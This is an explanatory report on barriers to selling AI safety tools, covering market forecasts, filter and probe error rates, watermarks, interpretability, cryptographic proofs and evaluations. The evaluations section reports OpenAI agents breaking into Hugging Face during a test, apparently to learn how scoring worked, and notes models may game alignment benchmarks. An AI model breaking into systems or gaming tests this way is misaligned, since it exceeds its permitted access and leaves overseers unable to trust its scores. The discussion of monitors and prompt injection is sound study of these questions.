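# Barriers to selling AI safety tools: immature technology, unclear demand and uncertain regulation

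## What AI safety tools are and who might buy them

AI safety tools are products and services that help an organisation find or reduce the risks from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or show that it has them under control. They include software that screens the questions people put to a chatbot, monitoring devices inside computer chips, and inspections by outside auditors. Many tools work in a laboratory or a trial, but few sell widely, and the people who build, buy and regulate them disagree about why.

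Organisations use different terms for this field. The British government uses "AI assurance" to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system works as intended and deserves trust. The US standards agency NIST and many banks prefer "AI risk management", while market analysts write about "AI trust, risk and security management". These terms overlap but do not cover exactly the same things, so two people measuring "the market" may be counting different things.

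### Five groups of tools

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) sort the tools, which they call "AI assurance technologies", into five groups in *Assuring growth*, a briefing paper for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank. They describe their list as illustrative.

Alignment technologies aim to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intended. The paper's example is automated alignment research, in which researchers use existing AI systems to help develop new alignment techniques. This is a research method, not a product a customer could buy. The same is true of most other entries in the group, such as "toy" models deliberately made to misbehave so that researchers can test remedies, or the mathematical safety guarantees that ARIA, a British public research agency, was funding with £59 million.

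Security tools protect AI systems from theft, tampering and unauthorised use. Products exist in this category, including Robust Intelligence's AI Firewall, which checks a deployed model's inputs and outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Its targets include prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will process. Security tools also include encryption and tamper-proof enclosures for chips.

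Buyers can already have AI systems audited by the British Standards Institution (BSI), whose Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service features in the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a plan for independent assurance firms. BSI examines a system's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that it performs as intended. It measures bias using an international standard so that a second audit would follow the same method. Other firms in this group, such as the British start-up Mindgard, attack their customers' AI systems to expose how those systems fail.

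Risk management tools help an organisation oversee the AI it builds or uses. The typical product is an AI governance platform, such as the one LuminosAI (2026) sells. CybExer's *AI Assurance Platforms*, a vendor's guide, lists the common functions: an inventory of every AI system in the company (including those that staff adopted without permission), risk assessments that follow the EU AI Act's categories, monitoring for declining performance, and a file of evidence for auditors. Much of this is record-keeping, which is easier to turn into software than alignment is.

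The fifth group, authentication, covers tools that identify AI-generated content and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. A digital signature, for example, adds identifying information to a file so that a viewer can trace the file's origin. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways also envisage IDs that would let a website identify the AI agent interacting with it.

### Who might pay

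Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are the smallest and most technically demanding group of customers. They have reason to pay for tools that protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and for specialist testing that their own staff cannot easily do. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that Deloitte bought in 2024, worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Article 55 of the EU AI Act also requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, document incidents and keep the models secure.

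AI developers can also make their own tools. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found that AI developers in general were both key consumers of assurance and the largest group of suppliers. DSIT suggests this is because developers, unlike outside suppliers, know how their models were built. A start-up selling to an AI developer therefore competes with the developer's own engineers.

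Far more companies deploy AI without training it. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecasts what organisations will spend to secure their AI in 2026. It expects them to spend $508 million on AI application security, which protects the AI products a company runs, and $433 million on usage control, which governs how employees use AI. It also expects them to spend $275 million on governance platforms and $251 million on AI gateways, which are checkpoints through which a company routes its traffic to AI models.

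These customers want to avoid embarrassment as much as harm. DSIT found that most users of assurance sought it to protect their reputation. It also found that specialised suppliers sold mainly to the financial services, life sciences and pharmaceutical industries, where checks were already routine. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* adds that being able to show its AI is reliable may help a company build better products and win consumers' trust.

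Governments also buy safety tools for the AI systems they use. A health service needs to know that a diagnostic system works on its patients, and an army needs to know that a targeting or logistics system will not fail in the field. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) studied one part of this public market in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*. According to the summary in techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security*, confusion over what suppliers offer, barriers to sharing information, lack of funding and slow procurement all hold demand back. Selling to the customer with perhaps the most to lose from an unreliable system is therefore slow. Unlike other buyers, governments can also pass laws that oblige companies to buy these tools.

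### From research result to product on sale

Engineers often use technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that began at NASA, to describe how close an idea is to becoming a dependable product. At level 1, researchers have observed a basic principle. By level 3 they have shown in an experiment that the idea can work, and at level 4 the parts work together in a laboratory. Levels 5 to 7 are trials in increasingly realistic conditions, ending with a prototype in the setting where customers would use it. At level 8 the finished system has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has worked reliably in ordinary use.

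AI safety tools sit all along this scale. Toy models of misalignment belong near the bottom. Pilots are in the middle. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the privacy organisation OpenMined have tried out secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments where an outside evaluator can examine an AI system without the developer exposing confidential material. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation started another pilot in February 2025, pairing testing firms with organisations that deploy generative AI. BSI's auditing service is at or near the top, since customers can buy it today. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways describe most research in the field as basic research with uncertain returns, which would place it in the lowest third, though they do not assign levels themselves.

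The scale suits tools that have a prototype to test, such as a filter or a chip enclosure. It suits audits less well because they have no such prototype, and their readiness depends on whether agreed standards and trained auditors exist. AI models also change quickly, so a tool that worked with one generation may need to be tested again with the next.

Level 9 also doesn't mean that a product sells at scale. The levels measure whether a tool works, and a working tool may still have no buyers. Some services are also hard to repeat cheaply. The UK government notes that assurance firms often tailor their work to each client by combining different processes. A firm that sells tailored work can grow only about as fast as it can hire.

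### The Social Market Foundation diagnosis

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways argue that most AI safety tools need investment in research and development before they can operate at scale, and that firms have three reasons to hesitate to invest.

Future regulation is uncertain both at home and abroad, so a firm that might build testing software does not know which tests the law will require and so cannot tell which to develop first. Nobody is sure, either, which tools AI developers, operators of computing infrastructure and ordinary businesses will find most useful. Demand is weak now, so a firm must spend on research in the hope that customers appear later.

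These difficulties plausibly reinforce one another. Customers hold back because the tools are unproven, so no one is paying for the trials that could prove them. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways wanted public grants, prizes and mandatory standards to break this cycle. But they did not rank or measure the obstacles, and they recommended that the government commission a study of the technical and market barriers, so the obstacles they list are best read as possible rather than established.

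The paper predicts that large firms such as Deloitte will avoid betting on AI safety tools because steadier work earns more reliable money, but it also reports that Deloitte bought Gryphon Scientific. These two claims are in slight tension, though both could hold if large firms will buy an established consultancy with paying clients but will not fund basic research. That would leave the riskiest part of the work to start-ups, which are least able to wait for demand.

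### How large is the market?

Published estimates of the market's size in 2030 differ by a factor of more than thirty. The largest, which is central to Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways's case, comes from Juniper Ventures, an American investment firm. It puts the worldwide market at $1.6 billion in 2023 and $276 billion in 2030, which implies average growth of about 109% a year.

There are two reasons to be cautious about Juniper's $276 billion forecast. Juniper invests only in AI assurance, according to DNV, a Norwegian assurance company that committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund. Juniper therefore has an interest in a large forecast. Its definition is also unusually wide. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, who took theirs from Juniper, say that it covers technologies that "do not yet exist or are still in their infancy". Much of the $276 billion would therefore have to come from products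 that nobody could buy when Juniper made the forecast.

DSIT estimated that 524 companies supplied AI assurance in the UK in 2024 and together generated £1.01 billion. Only 84 of them specialised in assurance. The rest were 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that had adopted AI and did assurance in-house. In the narrower market of cyber security for AI systems, the UK government's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* found only 66 providers, 14 of which did nothing else.

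The £1.01 billion is gross value added, which is what firms earn from sales minus what they pay other firms for the goods and services they use up. If an auditor charges £100,000 and spends £40,000 of that on cloud computing and outside specialists, its value added is £60,000. Economists prefer this measure because adding up sales would count the £40,000 twice, once in the auditor's sales and once in its suppliers'. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) put the whole AI sector's value added at £11.8 billion, about half its revenue of £23.9 billion.

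If the same ratio held for assurance, British sales would have been roughly £2 billion in 2024, more than Juniper's estimate for the entire world a year earlier. The ratio is borrowed and may be wrong for assurance, but no plausible correction would make the two figures cover the same thing. DSIT counted consulting, advice and training alongside technical tools, and included assurance work by companies whose main business lies elsewhere.

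Two official projections for 2035 start from this same £1.01 billion. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, a summary by the consultancy that did the economic analysis for DSIT, gives £6.53 billion. It assumes that the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, roughly 18% or 19% a year, even if many of the present barriers persist. The minister's foreword to DSIT's report is less clear, since it says growth beyond that figure would follow "if action is taken". The 2025 roadmap gives £18.8 billion, or growth of about 30% a year, on the condition that the country removes barriers to widespread AI adoption. The government published no method for this projection. Its condition concerns the use of AI in general. If more companies use AI, more of them will need someone to check it. The £18 billion in Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways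 is a different figure, the annual revenue British firms would earn in 2030 if they captured 8.5% of Juniper's $276 billion.

DSIT also compared the market's estimated turnover with what buyers might be willing to spend, and found a gap of £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion. The upper figure is nearly five times the lower, which shows how uncertain potential demand is.

Gartner's August 2026 forecast is more recent and narrower, covering only spending on securing AI. Gartner expects that spending to reach $2.8 billion in 2026, $4.8 billion in 2027 and $7.7 billion in 2028. Because Gartner counts software and platforms, the forecast probably excludes alignment research and most auditing services. The breakdown is less exact than it looks because a category called "other" makes up nearly half the total.

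Other analysts of security and governance tools forecast similar sums over longer periods. GlobeNewswire's *AI Trust Risk and Security Management Trends Analysis and Growth Forecasts* (2025) advertises a study that forecasts growth in this category from $2.34 billion in 2024 to $7.44 billion in 2030. Dell'Oro Group, whose forecast appears in ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030*, expects security for AI systems to grow from virtually zero to nearly $8 billion by 2030.

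| Source | What the figure covers | Start | Forecast | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper Ventures, in Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways | All five groups of tools, worldwide | $1.6bn (2023) | $276bn (2030) | 109% |
| Frontier Economics | UK value added, past growth continues | £1.01bn (2024) | £6.53bn (2035) | 18–19% |
| UK government | UK value added, barriers to AI adoption removed | £1.01bn (2024) | £18.8bn (2035) | 30% |
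| Gartner | Spending on securing AI | $2.8bn (2026) | $7.7bn (2028) | 65% |
| GlobeNewswire | AI trust, risk and security management | $2.34bn (2024) | $7.44bn (2030) | 21% |
| Dell'Oro Group, in ISE Magazine | AI systems security | Near zero | Nearly $8bn (2030) | – |

Much of the variation in market forecasts comes from differences in what they count. Berthoty (2025), in *AI Security Market Report*, complains that the label "trust, risk and security management" lumps unlike products together, and the study that GlobeNewswire advertises covers companies such as AT&T, IBM and Moody's Analytics, which do not specialize in AI safety. But forecasters disagree even about a single type of product. In *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030*, Forrester forecasts that spending on governance software will rise by 30% a year, while Gartner forecasts that its governance segment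 will grow by 77% in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

Gartner's figures also provide a rough check on Juniper's. Growth of 109% a year would take the market from $1.6 billion in 2023 to about $14.5 billion in 2026, five times what Gartner expects organisations to spend on securing AI that year. Products outside Gartner's definition could explain part of that gap, but the growth rates are harder to reconcile. Gartner expects growth in AI security, probably the most commercially advanced part of the field, to slow from 83% in 2026 to 69% in 2027 and about 61% in 2028. Juniper's $276 billion forecast is therefore a poor basis for planning. The numbers are more consistent with a market of a few billion dollars that is growing quickly in security and much less certainly elsewhere.

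### Four explanations

People disagree about why the market for AI safety tools is not larger when so many say they want safe AI. One view is that the tools are not ready, because they miss too much or because nobody can show how well they work. If so, a law that forced companies to buy them would mostly produce paperwork.

Others blame a lack of buyers. They argue that even good tools go unsold because the companies that would pay for them see too little benefit to themselves or cannot tell good tools from bad ones. A third group blames uncertain regulation. They argue that customers would buy if they knew what regulators will require and when, and that each delay or repeal gives customers another reason to wait. If they are right, purchases should increase once a legal requirement has a firm date.

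Supporters of the last view reject the premise. They say the market, which is young and has a few billion dollars in sales, is already growing faster than most industries and needs time more than rescue.

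## The case that the technology is not ready: tools that run inside AI products

Many AI safety tools may sell slowly because they do not yet work well enough for a company to rely on them every day. The best support for this view comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the evidence on advanced AI with guidance from more than 100 experts. The report judges technical safeguards useful but imperfect. Developers still cannot fully prevent their models from doing even well-known and plainly harmful things, such as giving instructions for a crime. There is also little evidence on how well safeguards perform across the many products that now contain AI.

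A company that builds a safety tool into a product needs the tool to miss few harms and raise few false alarms, since each false alarm may leave a customer's reasonable question unanswered. The tool cannot add much delay or cost, and it has to keep working when the company moves to a new model, which may happen several times a year. These needs conflict, because a stricter filter catches more harm but blocks more harmless requests, and a more thorough one takes longer and costs more to run.

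### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day and 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 in total, is harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones would catch 950 harmful requests a day, but it would also raise about 100,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be true. If people checked every alarm and each check took a minute, the company would need about 210 staff working eight-hour days.

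A better catch rate would barely reduce the share of alarms that are false. Even if the filter caught all 1,000 harmful requests, 99% of its alarms would still be false, because harmless requests are so much more common. For half the alarms to be true, the filter could raise only 950 false alarms a day, matching its 950 true ones. That is about 0.0095% of the 9,999,000 harmless requests, roughly a hundredth of its original false-alarm rate.

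Developers design around this problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built monitors to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When choosing the settings, DeepMind weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks.

### Filters and monitors

To build a filter, a developer first writes down what the product should and should not help with. The developer then collects or generates examples of both and trains a language model, usually one smaller than the product's own, to tell them apart. The filter scores each request or answer, and the product blocks any that score above a threshold. Activity monitors apply the same idea to longer stretches of work, such as an AI agent's progress through a coding task.

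Running a second language model alongside the first takes a lot of extra computing power. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, reports that an early Anthropic filter added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer users. According to the same paper, OpenAI monitors its Astra model whenever the model uses tools and acknowledges that this takes significant computing power.

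A probe requires less computation. It is a very small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token, or fragment of text. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a medium-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate language model.

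Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, used a probe to reduce the computing their filter needs. The probe scores every conversation and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a slower language-model classifier. The system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month starting in December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal and used 3.5% of the extra computing that the previous version needed.

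In the 10-million-request example, 0.05% would be 5,000 refusals a day. If 950 of the refused requests were harmful, about one alarm in five would be true, which is far better than one in a hundred. A buyer can conclude only so much from this result, because real traffic isn't labelled as harmful or harmless, so nobody knows how many harmful requests got through. The filter also covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few customers ask about.

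Harmful requests are harder to detect in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, their chosen probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests but 6.7% of harmless questions about security. It missed 8.6% of short harmful requests. A simple probe missed 14% of harmful requests in short inputs and 99% in very long ones. A better design reduced the 99% to 3%, so research could fix the problem, but a buyer who had tested the simple probe only on short inputs would not have noticed it.

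*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent result from Reflection AI, which built a probe for its own Beam model. The researchers split records of agents at work into short passages, had language models label over a million of them as harmful or safe, and trained the probe on those labels. When set to flag at most 5% of harmless records, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read the text. The probe slowed the system's output by only 0.6%, though it needed an extra processor. The harmless records were deliberately difficult, so the false-alarm rate on everyday work should be lower. But because language models wrote the labels, the 93.1% measures agreement with those models as much as success against real misuse.

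Most companies cannot build their own probes and would have to use a ready-made filter. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four of these filters on about 1,400 examples, around half of them harmful, from seven existing safety tests. The filters wrongly flagged between 4% and 19% of the harmless examples and missed between 11% and 50% of the harmful ones. They did worst on kinds of harm they were not designed to detect. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filters, and even one of the better-balanced ones, PolyGuard-8B, wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless user requests and missed about 9% of harmful ones.

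These rates come from difficult examples, and rates on everyday traffic can be very different. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3, a widely used free filter, wrongly flagged only about 0.06% of mathematics, programming and general knowledge questions.

| Source | Tool | Tested on | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Anthropic's two-stage filter | Real Claude traffic | At most 0.05% of all queries | Unknown |
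| *SingProbe Technical Report* | Llama Guard 3 | Everyday questions | About 0.06% | Not tested |
| Kramár and colleagues | Google DeepMind's chosen probe | Coding requests; short attacks | 0.7% | 8.6% |
| Kramár and colleagues | The same probe | Harmless security questions | 6.7% | – |
| Alfano and colleagues | Reflection AI's probe | Difficult records of agents at work | Set to at most 5% | 6.9% |
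| *TRACE* | PolyGuard-8B | Safety test prompts | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| Hu | Four ready-made filters | Seven safety tests | 4–19% | 11–50% |

The range of false-alarm rates, from 0.05% to 19%, helps explain why buyers hesitate. A filter's performance depends heavily on who is using it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first filter of this kind wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary chemistry questions but 26% of expert ones. A bookshop and a chemicals company could therefore buy the same filter and get very different false-alarm rates, and neither could predict its own rate from the seller's published figures.

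Determined attackers can also weaken filters and monitors, so performance on a fixed test may overstate the protection a customer gets.

Delay is also a problem for some products. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested filters on AI agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. The slowest filter, RoboSafe, made safe tasks take about 20 times as long. Another slightly shortened them, so the delay depends on the filter's design.

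Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers may need to combine several safeguards, so that one catches harms that another misses. However, each layer may add its own false alarms. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured how many of 100 harmless prompts a model failed to answer. With no safeguards, the model refused 8. With a typical filter, 26 went unanswered, the same number as with a probe on its own.

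### What happens when the model changes

A probe is trained on one model's activations, so a developer has to train a new one for each new model. Filters that read text are easier to reuse, but a more capable model can do more harm, so its developer may want stricter settings.

Anthropic's releases in 2026 show how unsettled this can be. Users of its Opus 4.7 model complained of a surge in false alarms, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. When Anthropic launched the more powerful Claude Fable 5 in June, it deliberately made the filters strict. They passed queries on some topics to an older model and triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure can't be compared with the earlier 0.05%, because one session can contain many queries and the new filters covered more topics. The company said it was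 working to reduce false alarms, but a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more of them while Anthropic adapted its filters to new threats.

In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut the number of biology questions sent to the older model by about 85%. Anthropic then released Fable 5.1, which was better at cybersecurity. It chose a wider safety margin for this model and said the filters would still block some harmless uses, though fewer than Fable 5's had at launch. A large developer with its own engineers can correct a filter within two months, but an outside supplier would have to do the same for every model its customers use.

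Filters that leading developers run around their own models are at level 8 or 9 on the readiness scale. Google DeepMind's probes, for instance, already work inside the public version of Gemini. Ready-made filters are also finished products and may deserve the same rating for everyday traffic. For customers in medicine, chemistry or security, they are closer to level 6 or 7, because their makers have not shown that they work on specialists' questions.

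Researchers could help by testing filters on samples of real traffic labelled by experts, and reporting the results separately for each industry. They also need ways to carry a probe from one model to the next without starting again. They could also make filters' confidence scores more reliable, so that a company can send only the doubtful cases to human reviewers. Hu found that all six general-purpose models tested were overconfident as filters, but that a simple statistical correction reduced this error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

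### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies content as AI-generated. It can be a slight change to the pixels of an image or the sound wave of an audio clip. Text watermarks usually work through word choice. In one common design, software uses a secret key to divide the words the model could write next into two halves and nudges the model towards one of them. The division changes from word to word, so a reader notices nothing. Someone with the key can later count how many words come from the favoured halves.

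For example, an unmarked text of 200 words would contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 is very unlikely to be chance, since fewer than 1 unmarked text in 100 million would score that high. In a text of 20 words, the same proportion is 14 favoured words, which about 6% of unmarked texts would reach by chance. The method therefore works better on long articles than on short posts. Editing also weakens the signal, because it replaces marked words with unmarked ones.

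A provenance record is a note in a picture's file that states where the picture came from. The program that makes the picture writes the record and can add a digital signature so that viewers can tell if anyone has altered it. But people can remove the record, and a screenshot would not include it, so a missing record does not show whether a picture is real.

Bengio and colleagues compare watermarks and records to fingerprints in a criminal investigation, which are useful even though people can tamper with them. They also report that detectors for unmarked content have limited success and may be unreliable. Their summary gives no error rates for any of these methods, which a newspaper or a court would need before relying on one.

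Adding a mark is a mature technology, at level 8 or 9 for provenance records, since phones and cameras have long stored similar information in their files. Reading a mark after people have copied, cropped and rewritten the content is probably at level 5 or 6. Even a perfect detector would find only the marks that developers chose to add, so its value depends on how many developers take part. The EU's requirement to mark AI-generated content may raise that number, but it cannot make the marks harder to remove. The most useful research would measure how often detectors fail on content that has passed through ordinary websites and apps. Developers also need marks that survive editing, and a detector that can recognise marks from many companies.

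### Interpretability tools

Interpretability tools examine a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does. A researcher typically gives the model many examples that involve some idea, such as deception, and others that do not, then looks for a pattern in the model's activations that separates the two groups. To test whether the pattern affects behaviour, the researcher can change it. If the model's behaviour also changes, the pattern is probably part of the cause.

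Such a tool would be valuable to an auditor because a model can behave well in a test and badly afterwards, and revealing what drives its behaviour might expose the difference. Bengio and colleagues describe a demonstration in which such tools helped evaluators find harmful behaviour, and note that Anthropic began examining its models' internals during safety assessments in 2025. But they conclude that these methods are uncommon and not known to work as well as other ways of evaluating a model.

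Probes are the field's main commercial success, but a limited one. A probe can detect that something resembles a cyberattack without explaining why the model would help with it. How much probes add is also disputed. A well-trained model already refuses many harmful requests, so a fair test should compare a monitor with those refusals. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) set each monitor to flag as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused. At that setting, the monitors caught no more harmful prompts than the model's refusals did.

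The results from Reflection AI seem to contradict this, but both findings can be true. Alfano and colleagues replayed a set of attacks on Beam and estimated that blocking everything the probe flagged would cut the share that succeeded from 8.27% to 0.56%, so the probe must have caught many requests that Beam had failed to refuse. But the probe also added false alarms to Beam's own mistaken refusals, whereas *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors* held the number of false alarms equal. Some of the probe's safety gain may therefore come from blocking more harmless requests.

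Probes have reached level 8 or 9 inside the companies that make them. Tools that would explain a model's behaviour well enough for an auditor to rely on them are nearer level 3 or 4. To advance these tools, researchers need test models with known hidden faults, to count how many faults a tool finds and how many it reports that don't exist. They also need to compare their tools with cheaper methods, as *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors* did.

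Even with better science, a company that rents the use of a model could not run an interpretability tool on it. The tool needs access to the model's internals, which most leading developers keep private.

### Proving facts about a secret model

Developers rarely want outsiders to see their model weights, but customers and regulators may want evidence about what the model is and how its makers built it. Cryptography offers one solution. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the model, which reveals nothing about the weights but would change if anyone altered them. The developer runs the model on a test and uses software to generate a mathematical proof that this exact model produced the answers. An auditor can check the proof without seeing the model.

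Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways hoped that methods like this could also show that a developer had used certain safeguards, or that the training data contained no sensitive information. They proposed a £10 million prize to develop them, which suggests they thought the methods were far from ready to sell.

The main difficulty is the amount of calculation. By the estimate Cunningham and colleagues use, a small model with 4 billion parameters performs about 8 billion operations per token. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 4 trillion operations, and the proof has to account for all of them. Leading models are much larger. Proofs about training would be harder still, because training takes far more computation than a single answer.

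Special hardware avoids much of this work. A secure chip can keep a model and its data encrypted while running the model, and it holds a secret key from its manufacturer. When a program starts, the chip records the program's fingerprint and signs it with the key. An auditor who trusts the manufacturer can then be confident about which program ran. This is much faster than a mathematical proof, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer instead of the AI developer. Bengio and colleagues add that such hardware cannot detect every kind of threat and that some methods need specialised equipment.

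Secure enclaves have reached level 6 or 7 for this purpose, since the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already piloted them. Cryptographic proofs about large models are probably at level 3 or 4. Buyers of either would want to know how much slower and more expensive the model becomes, but Bengio and colleagues' summary of hardware methods gives no figures. Researchers need to publish such figures for models of the size companies use, and to find proof methods whose computation grows more slowly with model size.

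A proof of this kind also shows only that a particular model took a particular test, not that the test was a good one. More ambitiously, some researchers are trying to guarantee mathematically that a model will behave safely. According to Bengio and colleagues, these guarantees assume that the model will face the same conditions in use as in testing, and nobody can yet produce them for large models.

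### Can an imperfect tool still be worth buying?

One objection to this case is that customers often buy imperfect products. Spam filters let some junk through and sometimes hid real messages, but people used them anyway because an unfiltered inbox was worse.

The comparison with spam filters is partly fair, because AI developers can also limit the harm from false alarms. A message wrongly sent to the junk folder is easy to recover. Similarly, Anthropic sent flagged questions to an older model instead of refusing them. Its two-stage filter also limits the harm, because a false alarm from the probe leads only to a second check.

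But spam is much more common than dangerous requests. If half of 10 million messages were spam, a filter with the same error rates would catch 4.75 million spam messages and raise 50,000 false alarms. About 99% of its alarms would be true, compared with fewer than 1% on the chatbot.

The chatbot's filter raises about 105 false alarms for every harmful request it catches, so it is worth having only if stopping one harmful request outweighs annoying about 105 customers, plus the cost of running the filter. Stopping a rude answer probably doesn't justify that, but stopping help with a biological weapon easily does. A filter that flagged only 0.05% of traffic and still caught 950 harmful requests would annoy about four customers for each one it caught.

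The reply therefore works well for filters and monitors, at least where the harm is serious or the traffic is ordinary. A shop whose customers ask about deliveries can use a ready-made filter and hardly notice its mistakes, but a security firm can't, because many of its legitimate questions look like attacks. Poor technology is thus a good explanation for slow sales to specialists but a weaker one for slow sales to everyone else.

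Watermarks are worth buying for some purposes, such as estimating how much AI-generated content a social media company carries. The company can tolerate errors, especially if it knows roughly how common they are, but a teacher deciding whether to accuse a student cannot. Interpretability tools can already give a developer's own researchers useful clues, which they can check in other ways, but the tools are not reliable enough for an auditor to certify a model on their evidence alone.

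The spam filter argument is weakest for cryptographic and hardware proofs. People would buy these to avoid having to trust the developer, and they would still have to trust the developer if the proofs were wrong 5% of the time.

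## The case that the technology is not ready: evaluations and audits

Evaluations and audits have less room for error than filters. A filter can be worth buying even if it misses some harm, but a customer who buys an evaluation or audit is paying for a conclusion. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. An audit compares a system or a company with stated criteria and ends in a reported judgement. A bank that buys either one wants to know how a model will behave next month with the bank's customers, and a score that does not help predict this is of little use.

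People who think the technology is immature argue that nobody yet knows how to reach such conclusions about powerful general-purpose models. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by the American advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

### How an evaluation works, and where it can fail

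Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help an amateur carry out a cyberattack. An evaluator has to turn this question into something measurable, such as the share of practice break-ins the model can complete. The evaluator then builds the tasks, gives the model tools and instructions that bring out its best performance, and scores the results. Finally, the evaluator infers from the score what the model would do for real users.

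An evaluation that measures the wrong thing can mislead. A quiz on computer security would be easy to mark, but a model could answer every question correctly and still be unable to break into any system. Some risks have no agreed measure. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no established way to test whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control.

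Bringing out a model's best performance is also difficult. A model may score low because it cannot do the task, or only because the evaluator gave it poor tools or too little time. In a test of dangerous abilities, a low score of the second kind makes the model look safer than it is. Providing enough tools and time can be expensive. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, let models spend up to $10,000 on a single long task, which was to speed up the training of a small language model.

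Evaluation scores also need a baseline for comparison. METR wanted to compare the models' costs with those of people doing the same work, so it interviewed two experienced contributors to the project and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each past improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. METR stressed that this number was very uncertain, even though training time is easy to measure. It is harder to judge whether a long answer would have helped a criminal.

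Models may also pursue the score in ways nobody intended. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. An evaluator who looked only at the final scores could have missed the break-in.

### Tests that wear out

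In January 2025, Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines. The best model at the time scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%. The two scores are not strictly comparable because Fable could use tools, but the rise averages about 3 points a month. Once the best models approach full marks, a test can no longer measure how much stronger the next model is.

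*Humanity's Last Exam* measures knowledge and reasoning, but tests that matter for safety also become outdated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study of the abilities models need to speed up AI research, reports that these abilities are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. This is a problem for anyone selling assurance that models are safe. An evaluator can argue that a model is safe because it fails a test of dangerous abilities, but that argument no longer holds when a later model passes. The evaluator then needs a harder test, or evidence that the developer's safeguards would stop people from misusing the ability.

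A test can also become less useful when its questions end up in a model's training data, because the model can then remember answers instead of working them out. Tests of behaviour have a similar weakness. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra notes that training may simply have taught the models to game them. An evaluator can keep a test useful for longer by making its tasks secret, but customers then cannot judge for themselves whether the test is good.

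All this raises the price of testing. If a firm spends $1 million writing a test that stays informative for 20 months, it has to recover $50,000 a month on top of the cost of running the test. The replacement will probably cost more, because harder tasks take longer to write and require scarcer experts.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that an AI agent deletes a customer's files without permission in fewer than 1 in 10,000 jobs. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The evaluator looks for the failure rate at which this chance is only 5%. When *n* is large, that rate is about 3/*n*, because (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ is close to 5%.

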